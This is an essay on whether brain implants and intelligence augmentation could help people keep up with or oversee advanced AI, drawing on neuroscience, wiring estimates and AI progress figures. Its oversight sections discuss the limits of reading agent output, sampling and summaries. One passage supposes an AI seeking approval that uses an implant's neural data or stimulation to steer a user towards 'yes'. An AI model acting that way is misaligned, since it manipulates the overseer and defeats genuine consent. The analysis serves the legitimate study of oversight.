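These limits are on the speed of learning, and time can overcome at least some of them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* reports that after about a week of practice and coaching, a monkey could control the cursor with patterns its neurons had not produced before. According to *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, introducing the change in small steps helps. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) rewarded mice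 for raising the activity of one chosen neuron. Within minutes, that neuron's activity rose more than its neighbours'. Connections in the motor cortex changed as the mice learned.

People also improve with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* follows T18, the paralysed man who started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 by attempting finger movements. The decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy was stable, so much of the gain came from T18 himself. Because he was attempting finger movements, his brain probably didn't need to produce unfamiliar patterns.

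An augmentation implant with a thousand new channels would therefore not give its user a thousand new controls on the first day. It might give a few dozen at first, and more after weeks or months. Sadtler and colleagues point out that the figure of ten patterns depends on the task and the animal's skill. All these experiments concern signals leaving the motor cortex. Learning to receive a new signal in areas used for abstract thought could be easier or harder, and nobody has tested it in people.

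### Could an implant install a skill or a textbook?

Jiang argues that nobody could copy a physical skill into the brain like a file. Suppose engineers recorded a pianist's brain activity and reproduced it in a beginner. The pattern would fit the pianist's finger lengths, muscle strength and sense of touch. The beginner has different hands, and much of the pianist's skill is hearing and feeling small errors and correcting them. A cyclist similarly learns how their own body balances on a particular bicycle. An implant might shorten the practice by giving clearer feedback or strengthening the right connections at the right moment, but the learner would still have to practise.

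This argument is convincing for playing the piano but less so for facts, which Jiang sets aside. Knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't depend on finger length.

*SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he considers "downloading" from one brain to another infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. This is the same translation problem as with the boiling point of ethanol, and a code that the brain learned to read, like braille, would avoid it.

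Transmission would be the easy part. A textbook of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits at 1 bit per character, which a home internet connection can send in a fraction of a second. Reading it takes

100,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 420 minutes

or seven hours, and learning it takes much longer. A student has to connect each new idea to others, work through examples and return to the material before forgetting it. An implant that delivered the words faster would shorten only the seven hours. One that made each reading last longer in memory could save far more of the student's time, and it would not need to know what was in the book.

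### Wiring distant parts of the brain together

Benson-Tilsen's main proposal, which he calls prosthetic connectivity, would link two parts of the brain to each other instead of linking the brain to a computer. Electrodes in one part would detect spikes, and each spike would trigger a pulse from electrodes in the other. This avoids the translation problem because the neurons at both ends would learn to use the signals, so engineers wouldn't have to know what they meant.

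His reasoning starts from the brain's shortage of space. White matter already fills about half of the human cerebrum, and its fast fibres are thick, so only a limited number fit. If wires take up less room than fibres, engineers could add connections that couldn't evolve for lack of space.

He also suggests linking brain areas that have few direct connections. Signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning, might go to the visual cortex, so that the person could "see" patterns in their own thinking. Or the motor cortex, which is good at assembling long sequences of movements, might learn to assemble sequences of thoughts. Both ideas are very speculative. The visual cortex might extract nothing from those signals that the rest of the brain doesn't already use.

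Animal experiments show that the basic mechanism can work. In 2006 Andrew Jackson, Jaideep Mavoori and Eberhard Fetz connected two sites in the motor cortex of monkeys, so that spikes at the first triggered pulses at the second. After a day or more, stimulating the first site produced movements more like those produced by stimulating the second, and the change lasted at least a week after the artificial connection ended. In 2013 David Guggenmos and colleagues used a similar link to bridge an injury in rats' brains, and the rats recovered nearly normal reaching within two weeks. Each link used very few electrodes. The results are impressive for restoration, but neither experiment tested whether a link made a healthy animal better at solving problems.

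Wires are not always smaller than nerve fibres, as Benson-Tilsen himself suspects. In the bundle that joins the brain's two halves, there are about 370,000 fibres per square millimetre, so each takes up 2.7 square micrometres. A Neuropixels probe is 70 micrometres wide and 24 thick, and records from 384 sites at once:

70 × 24 ÷ 384 ≈ 4.4 square micrometres per channel

The link's wiring takes slightly more room than the brain's own. It has an advantage only over longer distances, because a chip can combine many channels into one digital signal and send it through a single cable. The electrodes at each end still take up room and cause damage and heat.

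An artificial connection is also cruder than a natural one. A nerve fibre usually nudges each cell it contacts, and the cell adds up thousands of nudges before it fires. A pulse from an electrode makes hundreds of nearby cells fire at once. At a natural connection, the receiving cells can also send adjustments back, which they can't do along the wire. Benson-Tilsen would switch on a few connections at a time to keep any problems small.

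### Is a million connections a lot?

In a later essay, Benson-Tilsen guessed that a major improvement in problem-solving would probably take more than a million connections, while implants had fewer than 10,000. He thought entirely new pathways might need only tens of thousands. He did not calculate these figures, but they can be compared with the brain's own wiring.

Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, estimated how many fibres connect different areas of the human cortex. MRI scans show the relative size of the connections but not the number of fibres. To convert one into the other, they used the corpus callosum, the thick bundle between the two halves of the brain, where microscopes have revealed how densely the fibres lie:

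689 square millimetres × 370,000 fibres per square millimetre ≈ 255 million fibres

The researchers divided the cortex into 360 areas and applied the same conversion to every pair of areas. A second set of MRI estimates gave lower numbers, so the figures are reliable only to within a factor of about ten.

| Connection | Main estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair of areas in opposite halves | 1,300 | 130 |
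| Typical pair of areas in the same half | 6,200 | 1,100 |
| The two main language areas, left side | 0.8–2.5 million | – |
| Corpus callosum | 260 million | 110 million |
| All connections between areas | 2.4 billion | 840 million |

A million connections would add only 0.4% to the number of fibres in the corpus callosum. But that is about as many fibres as connect the main language areas, and 160 times as many as connect two typical areas in the same half of the brain. *The highways and byways of the brain* (Hilgetag and Zikopoulos, 2022) describes most cortical areas as linked by an "astoundingly small number of fibers". Compared with links this small, 10,000 electrodes between two areas might form a substantial new pathway.

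One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay, who had researched the subject for several years, argued from these findings that bandwidth was not the obstacle. Benson-Tilsen asked how that could be true if fibres fill half the brain. The reader answered that insulated fibres are so bulky that a modest number fills a lot of space. Rosen and Halgren's figures support this, since the number of fibres they estimate would take up about 96% of the white matter.

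The reader then proposed connecting the brain to simulated cortex on a computer. He guessed that if this worked at all, it would raise ability by at least seven standard deviations, to a level no human has ever reached. He based this partly on the correlation between brain size and ability, which is weak. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled studies of brain volume and intelligence and found a correlation of about 0.24, so volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in intelligence between people. Such data don't show what would happen if a brain became ten times larger.

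There is also evidence that a large number of connections can add little to general intelligence. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading between the brain's halves. Patients lose up to about 200 million connections, and tests show odd deficits. For example, they may be unable to name an object they feel with the left hand. Yet their scores on ordinary intelligence tests usually change little. This doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, because losing old connections is not the reverse of gaining new ones, but it does suggest that where connections go matters more than how many there are. The operation also suggests that new long-range connections could give seizures new routes.

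### Two brains, or an extra one

Two people's brains could be linked in the same way. Benson-Tilsen guessed that this might need a hundredth as many connections as adding to a single brain would, since each person would gain access to a complete, working second brain. The participants in BrainNet exchanged less than a bit at a time, so their experience is weak evidence of what thousands of connections would do.

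Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family and visiting journalists report that one can sense what the other sees or tastes. Researchers have published little formal testing, but if the reports are right, two brains can learn to share some sensations. The twins had this connection from birth, while two adults would have to learn each other's signals with brains that had developed separately. A link between adults would also have to compete with speech, which already lets people share their conclusions.

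Serruya wants to add thinking capacity instead of channels. He proposes a "parallel substrate" with brain-like circuits that would develop alongside the person's own brain. He is sceptical of current experiments with neurons in dishes, in which a computer turns the problem into pulses, the neurons alter the signal, and another program interprets their response. He thinks most of the learning happens in that last program. Claims that living neurons save energy also tend to leave out the energy used by the computers around them.

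A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *research direction be the agi you want to see in the world*, would use an artificial neural network as the extra part. The network would connect to the brain through electrodes, learn to predict the brain's activity, and write activity back. Its authors say they are not neuroscientists and call the idea highly speculative.

Both plans answer Serruya's own objection about the bonobo, because they would change the architecture as well as the number of channels. Bostrom's argument also applies to them. If the extra part can think usefully, it could do much of that thinking in a box on the desk and show the results on a screen. Connecting it to the brain would be worthwhile only if the person could use its half-finished work, such as a hunch or a sense that two problems are alike, before anyone could put it into words.

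## Can augmented people take the place of advanced AI?

A machine that could think on its own might not need a person at all, which weakens the case for augmentation as an answer to advanced AI. Several well-known people still support the idea. Elon Musk wants brain-machine links to help people keep up with AI, and Sam Altman has argued that people should merge with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen want much smarter people to exist before much smarter machines do. Others hope that links will make people better at working with AI and overseeing it. These claims need different evidence, and a device could achieve one of these aims without advancing the others.

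### Talking to a tree

Musk gave the latest version of his argument to Chinese state television in September 2026. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he said that people communicate at 100 bits per second at most, while computers exchange trillions, so even a friendly AI would find talking to a person like talking to a tree. He argued that anything that speeds up human communication would improve alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) adds that Musk concedes today's implants fall far short of the bandwidth he wants.

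By these figures, even a very good link would hardly change the situation. Even if Musk got the megabit per second he once hoped for, a computer exchanging a trillion bits would still be ahead by

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 times

However, the comparison uses raw bandwidth for computers but the task-relevant rate for people. It would be fairer to measure both in text. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, writes 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a large model. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 2,250 words a minute, or about 190 bits per second at 1 bit per character. Speech conveys 13 bits per second, so the agent is about 14 times as fast as a person talking. The gap becomes enormous only because a company can run thousands of agents at once, while an implant doesn't create copies of a person.

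It is also unclear whether slow communication causes misalignment. A person can state a goal in one sentence, and an AI can misunderstand or ignore it no matter how quickly the sentence is sent. More bandwidth would help if the person had more to say about what they wanted and could say it only through an implant.

Musk himself no longer seems to expect people to stay in charge. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) reproduces in Chinese an October interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, in which Musk argued that people can't keep final control over machines vastly more intelligent than they are. He expected such machines to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and he put his hope in training AI to be curious and to seek the truth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he compares humanity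 to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He now thinks humanity could consider itself successful if it started a superintelligence that spreads beyond Earth. If Musk is right about control, a link might let people communicate with such an AI, but it would not make them its equals.

### One team

Altman used the same image in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He guessed that people would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". In a merge, everyone would belong to one team whose members care about each other.

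The argument depends on the merge giving people and AI common aims, and a connection alone doesn't do that. A phone can connect a fraudster to a victim without giving them common aims. Altman's idea of a merge was also loose enough to include becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which requires no implant. He thought the merge had already begun, with phones and social media feeds determining what people do and feel.

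Altman's public language has since become milder. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his 2025 view that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with the 2017 post. FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) objects that such plans present the merge as fate. This is fair, because Altman's claim that nobody can stop the merge is a prediction about what people will choose, and they could choose otherwise.

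Alex Blania, who co-founded Merge Labs with Altman, gives a less dramatic reason for wanting links. He told Core Memory that a device to help people imagine and understand more is "equally important as AGI itself", because it would make the technology meaningful to people. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Blania's hope doesn't require people to match AI. A person can enjoy understanding a proof that a machine found, so an implant that helped them understand it would be valuable even if they never contributed to mathematics.

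### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, and in Time in 2023 he argued that we should "shut it all down." In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international ban on building it, and they see making people smarter as a possible next step. Yudkowsky thinks today's researchers are too ready to believe that a method of controlling AI will work, and that people with much better judgment might recognise a method that won't work before everyone's lives depend on it.

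Benson-Tilsen agrees that people alive today can't work out how to make AGI safe. He wants many people who are seven standard deviations above average in problem-solving, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. A little over 100 billion people have ever lived, so probably no one has ever reached that level.

His preferred method is genetic. He proposes choosing or editing the genes of an embryo so that it carries many variants associated with high IQ. Existing genetic scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ between people. He rounds this down to a ninth and takes the square root to estimate how much of the selection on the score would carry over to IQ. Ten standard deviations of selection would give

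10 × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations

or about 50 IQ points. That would be extraordinary, though still less than half of his target, and it assumes that the scores keep working far outside the range in which researchers tested them. The children couldn't consent, and biologists haven't yet solved how to give the edited cells the chemical markings that normal development requires. The children would also need two decades to grow up.

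Benson-Tilsen calls most brain-machine links "weaksauce" because he thinks programmers don't know how to write code whose output would help a brain reason. He takes links between brain areas, or between two brains, more seriously, but they need electrodes that do less damage. His position therefore gives little support to a company that wants to build a faster connection to a computer. The reader who suggested connecting brains to simulated cortex is more optimistic about implants, but he left the field to work on AI alignment because he doubted there was time to raise even one generation.

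### A hundredfold in one trial

The time available depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

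If Neuralink's pivotal trial takes two years, and AI keeps improving at the same rate, the trial will last

24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings

which is about a hundredfold increase. A time horizon of 27 hours would become 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work. The next table applies the same arithmetic to implants.

| Measure | Doubling time | Increase in two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI time horizon (METR) | 3.6 months | 100-fold |
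| Channels per implant, on Neuralink's schedule | 8 months | 8-fold |
| Electrodes in human implants, 2006–2024 | 5.3 years | 1.3-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once (Stevenson and Kording) | 7.4 years | 1.2-fold |

This illustrates the difference in pace, but it would make a poor forecast. Extending the same arithmetic over the ten years that a person might keep an implant gives 33 doublings, after which AI would be completing tasks that take one person more than 100 million years. The trend will change before then. The rows also measure different things, since a person with eight times as many channels isn't eight times as capable.

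The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated an earlier version of the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If it were 10% longer, the two-year increase would be 67-fold, and if it were 10% shorter, the increase would be 170-fold. The time horizons were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3.

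However, a tenfold increase in task length can be a bigger step in difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the best models are now well past 30-minute tasks.

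A stronger objection comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For the same models, the METR-style estimates of the task length that AI completes 80% of the time are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam puts OpenAI's figure at only about 12 minutes, and it grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Real work is messier than a test, and an AI that can finish a day-long programming task may still fail at a short one with unclear instructions.

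This is good evidence that the hundredfold increase would not produce a hundredfold increase in useful work. It is much weaker evidence that implants could catch up with AI, because even if AI's useful time horizon took two years to double, it would still grow faster than the number of electrodes in human implants has grown so far.

AI is also speeding up its own development. METR studied one of the leading companies in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research done by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so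 outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate.

### What AI has already solved

Advanced AI already competes with people in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

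OpenAI's models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation is too hard to do efficiently. Google DeepMind's agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

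An implant that cut the time a mathematician needs to look up a lemma by 18% would have made no difference to these results. Matching them would take people closer to those Benson-Tilsen wants, and nobody knows how to produce such people with electrodes.

People still have an advantage over AI in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen care most about these kinds of judgment. But people have this advantage without implants, and no implant has improved anyone's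 judgment.

### How many agents can one person follow?

A more modest hope, which fits this division of labour, is that links could help people oversee AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people may need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep a collective grasp on the world. The simplest version would be an implant that let an overseer take in text faster.

An average reader manages 238 words a minute, and the agent assumed above writes 2,250:

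238 ÷ 2,250 ≈ 0.11

So one person can follow about a ninth of one agent's output. If an implant made reading ten times as fast, the person could just keep up with one agent. A tenfold speedup is a very generous assumption, because people who read at several times the normal speed usually understand much less, as Keith Rayner and colleagues concluded in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016).

The table applies this to the Navier–Stokes project. It assumes that all 10,000 agents wrote without pausing and that a reader works 2,000 hours a year.

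| | Normal reading | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents one person can follow | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| People needed to follow 10,000 agents | 95,000 | 9,500 |
| Years for one person to read all 88 hours of output | 4,200 | 420 |

Real agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to run, so the true figures are lower. But even a tenth of this output would be far too much for one person.

Nobody would try to read everything the agents write. If another AI cut the text to a thousandth of its length, an ordinary reader could follow about 100 agents, so a summary helps a hundred times as much as the implant. But the reader has to trust the summary, and a summariser that shares the agents' blind spots may leave out what should worry an overseer.

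An overseer can also check a random sample. Suppose agents write 10,000 reports a day, ten contain a dangerous mistake, and the overseer has time for ten reports. The chance of finding at least one of the mistakes is about

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

Reading 100 reports raises this to nearly 10%. Faster reading helps here, almost in proportion to the speed, but nine more overseers would achieve the same without surgery. An implant would be needed only if one mind had to hold all 100 reports together, for example to notice that several harmless-looking actions formed part of a harmful plan.

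Mathematics has a better way around the reading limit. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a proof, so a person has to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. Engineers can check some software in the same way. This leaves people more time for the tasks that machines can't check reliably.

### Waiting for the person

The reading calculation doesn't measure how much a person slows the work down. Suppose a project takes AI eight hours, and a person then spends two hours reading the results and two hours deciding what to do. The table shows what happens if AI becomes a hundred times as fast.

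| | Person reads normally | Person reads ten times as fast | No person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes 8 hours | 12 hours | 10.2 hours | 8 hours |
| AI takes 5 minutes | 4.1 hours | 2.3 hours | 5 minutes |

Faster reading saves 15% of the time with the slower AI and 44% with the faster one, so the implant becomes more valuable as AI improves. This is the strongest argument for Musk's concern about bandwidth. But leaving the person out saves far more time, and the temptation to do so also grows as AI improves. Once reading is faster, nearly all the remaining time is spent deciding, which more electrodes may not shorten.

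Companies may also find that the person adds nothing to the result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, because people overruled good advice and accepted bad advice.

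In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at directing their machines. Chess programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. A faster link between the player and the program wouldn't change that.

People should stay involved in some decisions even if they slow the work down or make the results worse on average. A court, for example, wouldn't let a machine decide its verdicts just because the machine was faster. In such cases, the person is there to take responsibility and to be able to say no, which only works if they understand what they are approving.

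### Who decides in a merged system?

People can already hand work to AI through an implant. In *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, Губайловский describes a participant in Neuralink's VOICE trial who called up the AI agent Grok by thought and gave it a task. This is very useful for someone who can't speak. The participant chooses the task, and the agent decides how to do it.

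Now imagine a far closer connection, in which the machine does 99.9% of the thinking. The person might still be in charge, since a passenger who names a destination contributes very little to the driving. What matters is whether the person could have chosen differently and would have known when to. If the machine selects the options, describes their consequences and predicts which one the person will approve, the person's "yes" carries little information. A choice that an observer can predict with 99% confidence conveys only

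−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

A predictable answer can still be sincere, so this doesn't prove that the person has lost control. But people tend to stop checking machines that are usually right. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found this complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns the problem into a simple model. Its main assumption is that any thinking that makes consent genuine must take place in the user's own brain. Let *Φ* be the brain's processing capacity and *F* the information it exchanges with the machine. The capacity for genuine consent depends on both:

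*C* = *g*(*Φ*, *F*), with *F* ≤ *Φ*

The brain has to handle everything that passes through the link, so *F* can't exceed *Φ*, and *C* can't exceed *g*(*Φ*, *Φ*), however powerful the machine is. In the model, AI ability grows exponentially, so AI eventually overtakes any person with a link who insists on genuine consent.

How long would a link delay that moment? If AI ability doubles every *T* months, then multiplying a person's ability by *m* buys *T* × log₂ *m* months. Using METR's time horizon as a very rough stand-in for ability, a link that made someone ten times as capable would buy

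3.6 × log₂ 10 ≈ 12 months

That is less time than the clinical trial would take.

The model contains no measurements, and its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. One could object that a machine might eventually become part of the person, as a memory aid may for someone who relies on it every day. Kitamura's solution is to add brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and count them as part of the user's brain. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because if an organoid did most of the thinking, it would be just as reasonable to ask whether the original person was still deciding. Kitamura acknowledges that large organoids put the user's identity at risk.

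In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease whose deep brain stimulation let him move but made him manic. With the stimulation off, he could think clearly but couldn't leave his bed. His doctors considered him fit to decide only in that state, and he chose to have the stimulation on and live in a psychiatric hospital. A memory or reasoning implant that also changed its user's preferences would raise the same difficult question of which state the user should decide in, perhaps without such an obvious difference between the two.

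### Would a link make people easier to manipulate?

Altman admitted in 2017 that he found it very hard to resist what algorithms steered him toward, and that he had been "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made an effort to stop. Those algorithms relied mainly on what he clicked, watched and typed. An implant that recorded more than its user's commands could also show how the user reacted to things they never clicked on. A company trying to hold the user's attention, or an AI seeking approval for a plan, could use those reactions to find out which arguments worked before the user had said anything.

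Even poor sensors can reveal private information. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues recorded volunteers with cheap EEG headsets while showing them pictures of bank cards, places, digits and the like. The brain responses cut the uncertainty in guessing private facts, including the volunteers' banks and PINs, by about 15–40% compared with random guessing. The volunteers had to look at pictures chosen for the purpose, so nobody could have read these facts from idle thoughts. But an app that showed such pictures during a game might be hard to spot.

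Stimulation offers a more direct way to influence a person. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in patients who were awake during surgery. The patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, and experienced the intention as their own. At higher currents, some believed they had moved when they hadn't. Implanting a political opinion would be much harder, because it would require a map of beliefs that no one has. Changing someone's mood or confidence needs much less precision, and a small push towards "yes" might be enough if the person's main job is to approve an AI's proposals.

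Most manipulation won't need an implant, though. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that quietly favoured one side. Those who did were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted towards it too.

An implant might still be worse, because the user can't put it away and may not be able to tell its suggestions from their own ideas. Engineers can reduce the danger by having the implant decode commands on the device and discard the rest of the neural data, and by using hardware that an AI can't alter to limit and record all stimulation. A user who depended on the implant would also need someone else to have access to those records, because the user's own report isn't an adequate check if the implant changes how they feel about a choice.

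### Could AI build the link?

The comparison of pace assumes that implants keep improving at their old rate, and AI may change that. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman suggests that the world might go from a breakthrough in materials one year to true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces the next. His technical hope is reasonable, though Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, criticises the essay for assuming that things will turn out well by default. Speech decoders already owe much of their accuracy to AI, which could also help design thinner electrodes, quieter chips or the fast proteins that Merge Labs needs.

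It can do less about the time needed to see whether an implant is safe. Suppose a new implant normally takes ten years, six for design and animal tests and four for following patients. If AI made the first part ten times as fast and left the second unchanged, the total would be

6 ÷ 10 + 4 = 4.6 years

Good simulations might shorten the second part too, but regulators would need strong evidence before accepting a prediction about how a brain will react to an implant over decades. By the time AI can do six years of neuroscience in seven months, it will probably do most of the research that augmented people were supposed to do. People might still want the implants for other reasons, including curiosity and wanting to understand what the AI has found.

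Rapid progress in AI isn't certain either. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before, but he isn't sure that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it down. If that happened, there would be more time to develop implants.

Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to three years, time horizons over a two-year trial would grow by about 60% instead of a hundredfold. That might leave time for some overseers to get a useful implant, but it would not be nearly enough for Benson-Tilsen's plan. Even if the first genetically enhanced children were born in 2035 and began research at 22, time horizons would have doubled another ten times by then, growing about a thousandfold. His plan needs something close to a complete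 halt, which is also what Yudkowsky wants. Benson-Tilsen adds that delaying AI helps only if people have some way out to work on in the meantime.

### A few better researchers

Augmentation might matter even if few people receive it. Science depends heavily on a small number of researchers, and a modest gain at the top of the range takes someone to a much rarer level of ability. In a normal distribution, about one person in 32,000 is at least four standard deviations above average, and about one in 290,000 is at least four and a half above. If an implant could raise a few leading researchers by half a standard deviation, it might help more than hiring dozens of ordinary ones, because some problems need a single person who can see the answer.

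Timed stimulation improved memory in patients with head injuries by about half a standard deviation. Patients with good memories showed no clear gain, and nobody has tested leading scientists. Better recall of a word list may also do little for the insight needed to solve a hard problem.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that enhancing human intelligence would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner, because more intelligent people would speed up all research, including work on AI. He still thinks enhancement could improve the outcome, because the danger from superintelligence depends more on how well people handle the transition to it than on when the transition happens. Unlike the risk of an asteroid strike, which grows with the time humanity is exposed to it, this danger comes mainly from the transition itself.

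Bostrom also expects intelligence to help more with controlling AI than with building it. Developers can make AI more capable by trying things and keeping what works. They may not get a second attempt at controlling a superintelligence, so they have to foresee problems, which greater intelligence should help them do. This argument was stronger in 2014, when people did all the research. AI now does a growing share of the trial and error, so a few enhanced researchers would speed up AI development less than he feared. They might still help where machines remain weak, such as in judging whether a safety test measures the right thing.

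The effect depends on who gets the implants. AI companies could afford them first and would have an obvious use for researchers who think faster. If they gave implants to the people making models more capable before the people trying to control those models, the same gain of half a standard deviation could make the transition harder to handle.
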